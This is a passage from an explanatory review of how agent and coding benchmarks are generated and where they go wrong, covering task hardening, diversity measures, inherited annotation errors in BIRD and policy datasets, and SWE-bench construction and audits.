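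The difficult customers and decoy records seem to explain most of the drop in scores. Keren and colleagues ran two agents on the airline and retail tasks before and after the hardening step, and success rates were 36% to 55% lower afterwards. Hardening doesn't change the gold sequences, so broader coverage can't explain this drop. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, the Gemini-3-Flash agent scored 0.44 on the hardened retail tasks. If hardening reduced its score by a similar percentage, it would have scored between 0.69 and 0.98 before hardening, a range that includes its 0.88 on the old tasks.

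A smaller experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, gives similar results. Four agents scored between 84% and 86% on 50 tasks that TASTE generated, and between 50% and 60% after it hardened them. On 24 of AppWorld's own tasks, the same agents scored between 42% and 88%, and three of the four did better on TASTE's unhardened tasks. So the newly sampled sequences didn't make the tasks harder, and they barely distinguished between the agents. But each agent ran only once per set, and the two sets contained different tasks.

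How far success rates fell also depended on which model rewrote the tasks to make them harder. With GPT-5.2 they dropped by only 16% to 37%, less than with Gemini, so Keren and colleagues chose Gemini. Longer sequences probably contributed too, since agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long gold sequences than on those with short ones.

Invalid tasks probably explain little. Of the 278 tasks, 15 were not solved by any agent, and Keren and colleagues examined these by hand and judged them all valid. At least one agent solved each of the others without hints, so few can be impossible. Some could still be ambiguous, and Keren and colleagues don't report a human review of a random sample.

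### Varying the arguments and the wording

TASTE measures variety only in the order of the tools. Greenstein and colleagues focus on the values in the calls and the way users phrase their requests. Varying these matters most for an agent with few tools, such as a calendar assistant, because there are few ways to combine its tools.

Their method builds a set one item at a time. It generates several candidates, discards invalid ones and keeps the one that adds most to the variety of the set so far. For a measure D, an existing set E and a candidate c, that contribution is

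D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E)

This is a greedy method, because it takes the best candidate at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

The pipeline picks a tool, then its arguments, and writes the request last, because Greenstein and colleagues found that the request and the call agreed better in this order. To choose a city, for example, a model lists 25 candidates. The pipeline picks five at random as options and temporarily adds the other 20 to the set of cities already in use. It then keeps the option that most increases the entropy of the combined set. The temporary additions make an unusual choice such as Nairobi more likely early on, when the set might otherwise contain only New York and London.

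A model then writes five requests for the finished call in each of five rounds, and a model judge rejects any that don't justify the call. The pipeline ranks the rest on each of eight measures of vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Because the raw scores have different scales, it combines the rankings by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each candidate. Feedback on earlier candidates guides the next round.

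Finally, the pipeline adds distractors, which are tools that the agent should not call. Many datasets choose them at random, so a request about hotels might come with a tool for currency rates. Greenstein and colleagues retrieve the 20 tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request, and a model removes any that could also answer the request. The pipeline keeps the most similar of the rest.

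The table compares the resulting 1,793 examples with equal-sized samples of requests from ToolACE and APIGen. For ToolACE, the first two rows use requests that a model had already reworded or given new details, which made them more varied.

| | Greenstein and colleagues | ToolACE | APIGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of argument values (maximum 4.32) | 4.32 | 3.44 | 3.84 |
| Vendi score of the requests | 171 | 152 | 137 |
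| Human rating of correctness (maximum 1) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The pipeline had optimised for the first two measures, so Greenstein and colleagues also used four that it hadn't. Their requests did best on three of these, and the reworded ToolACE did slightly better on the fourth. In a separate comparison of 1,240 requests from each dataset, theirs had a Vendi score of 166 and BFCL's had 129, although BFCL's requests varied far more in length.

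People rated the correctness of 100 examples from each set on four of Iskander and colleagues' criteria: specificity, coherence, solvability and parameter alignment. The new set was about as good as ToolACE and better than APIGen, so the extra variety didn't obviously reduce correctness. But its score of 0.87 means that raters found a fault in about 52 of their 400 judgements. Depending on how the faults overlapped, between 13 and 52 of the 100 examples had at least one. That is far too many for a benchmark, although the set was mainly meant for training.

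Greenstein and colleagues trained small models on ToolACE and APIGen. The models scored only 47% and 49% on the new examples, which the team takes as a sign that the benchmark is harder. The similar distractors could well have made it harder, but faulty examples would also have lowered the scores.

### When variety makes tests implausible

Arguments that are plausible individually can be implausible together, such as a hotel booking for ten guests in one room. When Greenstein and colleagues diversified every call in requests that needed several calls, variety scores rose but implausible combinations became too frequent. They now diversify only one call per request and have a model fill in the others to match. They don't report how frequent the implausible combinations were.

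Wang and colleagues measured a similar problem in T1, a set of conversations about tourist attractions. They removed most of the examples about certain types of attraction, which lowered the set's variety score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing words in the remaining requests raised the score to 0.65, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%. For example, a changed request might ask for sporting attractions while the assistant's reply offered museums or concerts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote whole new conversations instead, variety reached 0.70 and 99% of the examples were valid. A better generator can therefore increase variety with little loss of validity, although this result depends on the judgment of the model that checked the examples.

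A high score can also hide a new kind of repetition. In one sample of 20 social-media usernames from Greenstein and colleagues' method, the entropy was the highest possible, but at least 12 of the names refer to Marvel characters, including `ironMan`, `thorHammer2021` and `blackWidow_agent`. They all count as different because the measure detects only close resemblance between values, not a shared theme.

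Some reworded requests no longer match their tool calls. Greenstein and colleagues give five phrasings of a request for software engineers' salaries in Melbourne, all meant to produce the same call. One also includes a question about how current employees feel about the job market, which a tool for salary benchmarks is unlikely to answer.

TASTE has the opposite problem, because its model must invent a reason for every call in the sequence. In one retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The sequence adds to the benchmark's coverage, but few real customers would behave like this.

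### How generated requests compare with real ones

Many studies of generated tests use another model to rate how realistic the requests are. For example, *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares a pipeline that produces the tool calls before the question with Toucan, which generates questions directly. The calls-first pipeline produced more varied questions and a higher share of valid examples, 80.8% to Toucan's 15%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also rated the calls-first questions as more realistic, but a model's rating doesn't show whether a plausible question is typical of what users ask.

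*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions for a document question-answering system with questions that people supplied in a survey. The synthetic questions were detailed and covered the whole document collection, while people's questions were short, often a single phrase, and mostly concerned a few pages on topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the survey questions needed live data or a refusal, which standard synthetic benchmarks don't test.

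This difference can greatly change a score. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would include the right one for 54.5% of the real questions, but only 23.3% of the synthetic ones. The study covers document search rather than tool use, and people answering a survey may write differently than they would in daily use.

In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of agent benchmarks with real logs. They sorted 76,155 work sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands, by type of task. They then measured how much the mix of tasks in existing benchmarks differed from the mix in the logs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.34 for Claw-Eval, which was designed for OpenClaw, 0.62 for SWE-bench and 0.91 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. For the 281-task benchmark they made from the logged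 sessions, the difference was 0.15. It was 0.12 when they compared that benchmark with later sessions that had supplied none of its tasks.

All the users worked for one organisation, so a large distance doesn't mean a benchmark is unrealistic for everyone. People also wrote or selected most of the benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about model-written tests. Even tasks from real logs lose some realism. Lv and colleagues rewrote each request as a complete instruction, because real users often leave things unsaid, and they dropped tasks that a program couldn't grade.

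A builder who has logs of real sessions can keep a varied benchmark and still estimate everyday performance. Lv and colleagues do this by weighting the pass rate for each type of task by that type's share of real sessions. Suppose half of a benchmark's tests are flight changes and half are refund disputes, and an agent passes 90% of the first and 40% of the second. Its unweighted average is 65%. If nine out of ten real sessions are flight changes and the rest are refund disputes, its weighted score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. The separate pass rates still show that it handles refunds badly.

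## What errors and gaps does a generated benchmark inherit from its source dataset?

Conversion treats the source dataset's answers as correct. Live API-Bench, for example, takes its questions and expected answers from BIRD, so a mistake by BIRD's annotators can become a mistake in a tool-use test. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found annotation errors in more than half of the questions they examined from BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark.

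### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

For BIRD, Jin and colleagues examined Mini-Dev, an official selection of 500 questions from the development set, two of which are duplicates. Spider 2.0-Snow has much longer queries, but its developers have published the correct ones for only 121 of its 547 questions, so the audit covers those. The error rate for the other 426 questions could differ.

Each item has a question and a query, and many have a note of "external knowledge" that explains a term or a formula. Jin and colleagues counted an item as wrong if it had any of four kinds of error, and some items have more than one.

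| Error | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query contradicts the question | The question asks for values strictly between two limits, but the query includes the limits | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | The question asks about a post's owner, but the query finds the people who edited it | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | The formula for a patient's age ignores whether this year's birthday has passed | 28 | 9 |
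| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Items with at least one error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

An AI agent using OpenAI's o3 model did the first round of checking. It read each item, ran test queries on the database and wrote a report, at an average cost of $0.44 per BIRD question. It flagged 274 of the BIRD items. Two of the four researchers independently checked its reasons, all four discussed any disagreements, and they confirmed that 228 of the flagged items (83%) were wrong.

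They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added errors from an earlier manual review by SQL experts at Arcwise. That review had found 161 faulty items, 138 of which the agent also caught. Together, the agent and the review found 251 faulty items, so the extra search must have found the other 12.

Searching for repeats made sense because the annotators often repeated their mistakes. In five questions about California schools, they left out a filter that separates schools from school districts, after labelling the relevant column "unuseful". In four Spider queries, a function set the end of a date range to the first moment of the last day, so the queries missed nearly everything that happened that day.

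The true error rates could be higher, because nobody systematically reviewed the items that the agent passed. But some of the errors are debatable. For example, Jin and colleagues count a Formula 1 driver as having finished a race if the driver covered 90% of the winner's distance, while BIRD's annotators left out drivers who were a lap or more behind. An item also counts as wrong if its query is faulty but happens to return the right answer, so 52.8% is not the share of questions with a wrong answer.

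Both datasets had already gone through several rounds of checking. Spider's developers corrected 45% of their examples in one round and 5% in the next. BIRD's developers reported in September 2023 that they had checked every question in the development set and fixed all the errors they found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. They later released another edition, BIRD (2025), with corrected questions, notes and queries. The audit used older versions of both datasets, so its error rates don't describe the current ones. A benchmark converted from an older version keeps the old errors until someone converts the corrected version.

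### How the errors changed a leaderboard

To see how much the errors mattered, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 items from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48. They changed the query in 41, the question in 19 and the external knowledge in 17; some items needed more than one change.

In six cases the researchers also changed the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the same answer as the right one. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and sorting text puts an eleven-minute lap before a two-minute one. The original data contained no lap that would expose this mistake, so they added one that took over eleven minutes. They also reworded the question to make clear that it covered every year of the race and asked for the driver's ID.

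They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, and systems moved an average of five places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first, while MAC-SQL rose from fourteenth to fifth. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. GSR's score improved slightly, but it dropped nine places because others improved more.

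CHESS was often right when the answer key was wrong. On 12 questions where the researchers corrected only the reference query, CHESS went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and in 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had received credit on two questions for making the same counting mistake. An uncorrected benchmark can therefore reward a system for making the same mistakes as its annotators.

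Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the full set fairly well. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32.

That second figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 16 systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.7. Each question is also worth one percentage point, so a few changed verdicts can move a system several places when scores are close. The exact positions are therefore unreliable, but CHESS's 19-point gain is hard to attribute to chance.

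Rewording the questions also affected the ranking. When people corrected only the queries, and not the questions or notes, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one. A builder who fixes the answer key but not the ambiguous questions could therefore still get a misleading ranking. The corrected set may also be biased, because the researchers revised items for up to three rounds to reach agreement with their checking agent. This could favour systems that interpret questions as the agent does.

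### Why conversion keeps the errors

Elder and colleagues compared the results of the converted calls with those of the original SQL queries. This comparison could catch mistakes in the conversion but not mistakes in BIRD. If a BIRD query was wrong, calls that repeated its mistake would pass and correct ones would fail.

BIRD's question 46 shows how this happens. It asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The external knowledge says that these grades mean "K-12", but K-12 also includes kindergarten. The recorded query therefore ranks the schools by the wrong enrolment figure. Under Live API-Bench's SLOT rules, the test program would first join the table of schools to the table of enrolment figures, and the gold sequence would then have three calls:

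1. `filter_data` keeps the rows with code 31, which marks state special schools.
2. `sort_data` puts those rows in descending order of K-12 enrolment.
3. `retrieve_data` returns the name of the first school.

Suppose one school has 400 pupils, including 60 in kindergarten, and another has 380, including 20 in kindergarten. The gold sequence returns the first school, but the correct answer is the second, which has 360 pupils in grades 1 through 12 compared with the first school's 340. The test passes both checks because the calls run without errors and their output matches the original SQL result. An agent that gives the correct answer therefore fails the test.

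If the data didn't list kindergarten pupils separately, an agent could also fail for saying so instead of naming a school. If the same school came first with or without kindergarten pupils, an agent that named it would pass a check of its final answer but might fail a comparison of its calls.

The converted test may also leave out information that the question needs. BIRD supplies external knowledge with each question, but Elder and colleagues' prompts include only the question. For question 46, this removes the misleading statement about K-12, but it also removes the explanation of code 31. The agent then has to find the code's meaning in the column descriptions or infer it from the data. If the external knowledge contains a formula that appears nowhere else, a question that was clear in BIRD becomes ambiguous after conversion.

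The tools determine whether an inherited error affects the score. In the REST format, a single endpoint would run the whole query for question 46, including the mistake. An agent that chose this endpoint would get the recorded answer and pass, with no way to calculate a different one. The same error could therefore cause a careful agent to fail in SLOT without affecting its score in REST.

In SLOT, the joined table the agent starts with can contain errors. If a join repeats some rows, the agent has to count the duplicates, as the annotators did, to match the recorded answer.

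Some newer benchmarks let agents reach an answer in different ways. *VAKRA* (2026), which tests agents on database-backed tools and document collections in 62 domains, re-runs each agent's calls and accepts more than one valid route. This is fairer to an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way, but it doesn't help if the expected answer is wrong.

### How many converted tests are faulty?

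The audit's figure of 52.8% doesn't apply to Live API-Bench, because conversion changes the mix of questions. For example, SLOT's parser doesn't support SQL's BETWEEN operator, so it drops the questions where annotators wrongly included the limits of a range by using BETWEEN. It also drops nested queries, which could well contain more mistakes than simple ones. But a simple query that wrongly leaves in duplicates can pass through unchanged.

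The number of questions REST discarded gives a rough lower limit on the share of its remaining questions that have a faulty query. Jin and colleagues corrected the query in 41 of their 100 randomly chosen questions. At that rate, about 629 of all 1,534 questions had a faulty query. REST dropped only 277 questions, so even if all of those had faulty queries, about 352 of the 1,257 it kept (28%) would too. Because the sample was small, the lower limit could be nearer 16%.

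The same calculation gives no useful limit for SLOT. SLOT dropped 869 questions, more than the estimated number of faulty queries, so in principle it could have removed them all. That is very unlikely, because the parser selects queries by structure, not correctness. In both formats, some faulty queries will still return the right answer.

No published audit seems to measure the error rate of a tool-use benchmark converted from BIRD. The closest evidence is *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a benchmark in which agents move data into a warehouse and transform it into new tables. On 81 tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced tables that could be checked but failed the check. In 67 of those tasks (83%), the benchmark itself had at least one fault, such as wrong expected values, unclear instructions or graders that rejected harmless differences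 in format.

A task can contain many columns, though, and most of the individual mismatches came from the agent's errors. The researchers attributed 33% of the 660 mismatched columns to problems with the benchmark. After they revised the grader and removed 30 columns with unreliable values, the share of tables the agent got right rose from 22.7% to 32.5%.

These figures show that an agent benchmark with database tasks can have as many problems as a text-to-SQL dataset, but not how many of those problems came from a source dataset. Zanoli and colleagues examined only failures, so they wouldn't have found cases in which the benchmark accepted a wrong answer.

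### Tasks the source dataset leaves out

A converted benchmark also inherits the limits of its source. BIRD contains only queries that read data, as do WikiSQL and Spider, two older text-to-SQL datasets. Tests made from them never require an agent to add, change or delete a record, so an agent can do well on all of Live API-Bench without showing that it can issue a refund or that it knows when to ask before cancelling a booking. Mistakes also do less harm in these tests than in real work, because an agent that makes a wrong call can usually try again.

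Elder and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that tests that change data would need more infrastructure, because each attempt would have to run safely and start from the same state. Adding write operations would therefore take much more work than finding suitable questions.

The conversion rules leave out other kinds of task that BIRD does contain. SLOT and SEL exclude three main kinds of query:

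- **Nested queries**, such as finding the schools whose enrolment is above the county average. The agent would have to calculate the average before it could compare the schools.
- **Conditional expressions**, such as labelling each account as large or small according to its balance.
- **Alternative conditions**, such as finding customers who live in one city or another. SLOT and SEL support several conditions only if all of them must hold.

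Elder and colleagues excluded complex queries because such queries can be split into tool calls in several reasonable ways, which makes it hard to record a single gold sequence. The excluded queries are among those that would best test an agent's planning.

Every BIRD question also comes with a query that answers it, so a direct conversion never tests whether an agent can identify an impossible request, which can be a serious weakness. *VAKRA* gives agents rules about which tools they may use, and some of these rules make a question unanswerable. Accuracy on such questions fell as low as 2.4%, because even leading models failed to identify them as unanswerable.

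The subjects are also a poor match for most workplaces. BIRD covers 37 domains, but Live API-Bench uses only the 11 databases in the development set. Four of these are about Formula 1, European football, card games and superheroes, and together account for 507 of REST's 1,250 tools (41%). The two financial databases account for 152 (12%). The only database about schools covers one US state.

A bank that wants an agent for its own staff should therefore look at the results for each database as well as the average. Even the financial results would come from English questions about reading records. Conversion can narrow the range of languages further, as in UniToolCall, where Liang and colleagues removed every non-English request.

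### Errors in benchmarks based on written rules

Many agents have to follow written rules, such as an airline's policy on booking changes. Existing datasets of rules and cases are an obvious source of tests for this, but they have similar problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which a model must apply a policy to a case, all chosen because their data and code could be inspected. Language models helped compare the answers with the rules, and no legal or tax experts separately reviewed the results. The findings are good evidence of particular faults but don't give an error rate for policy benchmarks in general.

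RuleArena's tax section has 300 cases, and a program calculated the expected answers. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts credits from the tax and enters zero if the result is negative. The program doesn't replace negative results with zero. In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the program carries forward −$1,090. Its final answer is a refund of $387, when the taxpayer should owe $703.

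Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 answers. Xiao and Cai rescored responses from three models without running the models again:

| Model | Accepted with the original answers | Accepted after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4. Of the 61 newly accepted responses, 48 explicitly applied the rule that the program had missed, so the original benchmark had marked them wrong for following the instructions. Haiku also lost credit for one response that had happened to reach the program's wrong answer through a different calculation.

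As with the replay in *CrossEnv*, rerunning the program would repeat the mistake, because it would apply the same incomplete formula to the same numbers. But RuleArena had a separate program for analysing individual rules, which applied the step correctly. Comparing the two programs would have exposed the error.

### When a wrong answer becomes part of another test

An incorrect answer can do more harm if a pipeline reuses it as information for a later task. This happened in OpenExempt, a generated benchmark about which property people in bankruptcy can protect from their creditors. One of its programs calculates the maximum value each legal exemption can protect for each asset, but it applies every exemption only once, even when the benchmark's own annotations allow a married couple to claim it twice.

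The benchmark then gives these amounts to models as solved steps in harder problems. In one problem, the supplied maximum for a car is $4,450, but in the expected final answer, the car's full value of $8,200 is protected under the same exemption. Xiao and Cai found conflicts like this in 33 of 100 problems. They claim only that the final answer contradicts the step the model received, not that the final answer is legally correct. When they reran the program for the maximum amounts on 300 test records, it reproduced every published answer, including the inconsistent ones.

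To measure the effect on models, they adapted 69 of the problems and added assumptions that gave each one a definite answer, such as each spouse owning half of every asset. Each model tried every problem once with the published amounts, once with recalculated amounts and once with no amounts. The table shows how many of the 69 problems each model got right in each version.

| Model | Published amounts | Recalculated amounts | No amounts |
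|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

The wrong amounts affected Haiku much more than the other two models. In one problem, a couple had a car worth $54,990 and could protect $8,900 of it under the vehicle exemption and $30,850 under another, leaving $15,240 unprotected. Haiku gave this answer when the prompt included the recalculated amount or no amount. When the prompt gave the vehicle exemption's maximum as $4,450, Haiku used that figure and answered $19,690.

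All three models solved every problem without help, so the rules weren't too hard for them. Differences of one or two problems mean little with a single attempt, but Haiku's drop from 69 to 50 is large. On the published version, its score would have depended on how much it trusted the supplied figures as well as how well it could apply the rules. The same could happen in an agent test if a tool returned a wrong value inherited from the source dataset.

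Reference programs can also be wrong when their final answers are right. DeonticBench, another benchmark of legal and policy questions, includes a program for each case. Xiao and Cai ran 618 of these programs and found faults in 20, although the benchmark's scoring rule accepted every result. One program should give a taxpayer and her dependent father a tax exemption of $2,000 each. It counts the father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, so the total is still $4,000.

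This matters for conversion because a pipeline may reuse a program's steps as well as its answer. Basu and colleagues, for instance, turned the code behind ToolQA's answers into sequences of tool calls. Doing the same with the faulty tax program would produce a gold sequence that returned the expected total but contained two wrong steps. A grader that compared calls would then penalise an agent for calculating the tax correctly. A pipeline that reused the program to generate new cases would also omit the exemption for any taxpayer without dependents.

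### Rules lost in an excerpt

Sometimes the source dataset is correct and the conversion causes the error. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes questions from SARA, an earlier dataset about US tax law. For some questions, LegalBench gives the model a short excerpt from the law instead of the full text.

One question is whether a woman with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056 under a particular section, and the recorded answer is yes. Under the full law, she owes $17,544 plus 31% of her income above $76,400, or $24,056.17. But the excerpt stops just before the tax rates, and the worked examples don't include them either, so a model can't calculate the answer from the prompt. It could still pass by remembering the rates or guessing, so neither a pass nor a failure shows whether it can apply the rule it was given. Xiao and Cai don't estimate how many questions have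 this problem.

A program that compared LegalBench's answers with SARA's would find no error, because the answer is correct and only the evidence is missing. A solvability check might also miss the gap if the agent already knew the tax rates. The builder would have to check that the text given to the model contains every rule needed for the answer.

LegalBench also added a scoring fault to SARA's numerical questions. Its grader deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713, and it rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. Fixing both problems, without changing SARA's recorded answers, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model.

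The kind of fault determines how much work a repair takes. If only the recorded answer or the grader is wrong, a builder can correct it and rescore saved responses, as Xiao and Cai did for RuleArena and for SARA's numerical questions. Restoring the missing tax rates would change the input, so the builder would have to rerun every model.

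## What goes wrong when coding tests are taken from repository history?

A coding benchmark can take almost every part of a test case, including the grader, from a software project's public records. Projects keep their code in a repository, which stores every past version. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, users report bugs and ask for features in posts called issues. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that check how the software behaves.

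### How SWE-bench makes a task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that many later coding benchmarks follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, then kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, the pipeline restores the code from before the fix, adds the new tests, and runs them before and after applying the rest of the pull request. At least one test must fail before and pass after. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

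The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It edits the code, and the grader then runs the tests. The agent's changes, known as a patch, must pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. They must also pass tests that passed both before and after that fix, which show whether the agent broke anything else. The maintainers' patch is the reference solution, but an agent can pass with different code.

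SWE-bench draws its tasks from a narrow range of projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 tasks from Django, a web framework, or 37% of the total. Many tasks also had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Automating the collection

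Old code often needs old versions of other software, so building an environment in which it runs is the most laborious step. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier dataset that took more than 200 hours of manual setup. Their own pipeline, SWE-bench-Live, uses an agent that reads the project's instructions, installs the software the project needs, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes based on the error messages. A modified package index hides library versions released after the old code, because they often break it.

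*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper method. A language model reads the setup files, writes up to three installation recipes and can revise them after an error. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The follow-up, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), uses an interactive agent instead and covers 20 programming languages. It runs each project's tests three times to exclude tasks with unstable results, and keeps a task only if three language models all rate the issue as clear enough.

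| Pipeline | Starting pool | After the first filters | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | About 90,000 pull requests | Not reported | 2,294 from 12 repositories |
| SWE-rebench | About 450,000 pull requests | About 153,400 candidates | 21,336 from 3,468 repositories |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Not reported | About 580,000 candidates | 32,079 from 3,617 repositories |
| SWE-bench-Live | 8,577 repositories | 2,609 repositories | 1,319 from 93 repositories |

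SWE-rebench turned 4.7% of its pull requests into tasks, and SWE-bench turned 2.5%. These tasks are unlikely to be typical of software work, because the filtering removes projects that are hard to install or seldom add tests.

Passing these filters is weak evidence that a task is fair. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the engineers' ratings from SWE-bench Verified to label each task's quality. It judged the clarity of the issue correctly in 79% of 413 validation examples, but 329 of those examples had the same label, so always guessing that label would have scored 80%. On whether the tests were fair, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common label. The dataset includes these labels so that users can filter by them, but they are a poor substitute for the engineers' review.

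### Planting new bugs

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) sets up the current version of a project once, before creating any tasks, and then introduces bugs in many ways. A bug becomes a task if it makes at least one existing test fail, and a language model writes an issue describing it. The pipeline produced 50,137 tasks, mainly for use as training data, from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

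About half of all the candidates broke a test, but the yield depended on the method:

- Asking a model to insert a bug worked for 56.0% of candidates.
- Changing the code by fixed rules, such as removing a condition, worked for 40.2%.
- Asking a model to rewrite a function from its description, without requesting a bug, worked for 35.0%.
- Asking a model to undo an old pull request worked for 33.8%.
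- Combining bugs that had already passed the check worked for 96.9%.

A bug that breaks a test can still be trivial. *SWE-Hub* (2026) gives the example of a reversed comparison, and notes that edits to a single function rarely cause failures in distant parts of the program. It uses an agent to create bugs that span several modules. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead reverses real fixes and trains a model on the results to plant bugs like those developers make.

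### Tests written to check one patch

Maintainers write the tests in a pull request to check the change they are about to merge. They already know what their new functions are called and which problems they fixed, so the tests can rely on details that aren't in the issue.

OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to show type hints. The maintainers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name. The issue doesn't mention the function, so an agent that solves the problem without creating one of that name fails because the import error stops the tests from running.

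Tests can also cover more than the task describes. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with the same function. The SWE-bench Verified task based on it describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A benchmark can also accept a bad solution. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes another SymPy task in which the maintainers' patch fixed the reported problem but introduced random test failures, which they needed a second pull request to fix. The benchmark still uses the first patch as its reference solution, so an agent that submitted the same code would normally pass.

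SWE-bench's before-and-after check can't reveal whether a test is too strict or too weak, because it uses only the maintainers' patch. A builder needs a different correct solution that fails the test to show that it is too strict, and a wrong solution that passes to show that it is too weak.

Maintainers' reviews of passing patches suggest that the second fault is common. In *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis*, Vaughan describes a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the automated grader, and would have rejected about half. Maintainers also reject working code that doesn't follow a project's conventions, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the patches were wrong.

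### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It had chosen the ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

| Main fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
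|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. If the engineers were right about the 82 faulty problems, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Like the audit of ELT-Bench, it concentrated on failures, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions.

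OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. People added explicit requirements and function definitions to the tasks, which should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint example.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision from their reports. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.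 They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these results and, unlike the 59.4%, is a share of the whole public set. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The faults included strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

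OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, because issues and pull requests are records of people working together and often make sense only with the surrounding discussion.

### When the answers are public

Leakage, also called contamination, is especially likely when coding tests come from repository history, because models may have trained on the fix, the discussion around it and later release notes.

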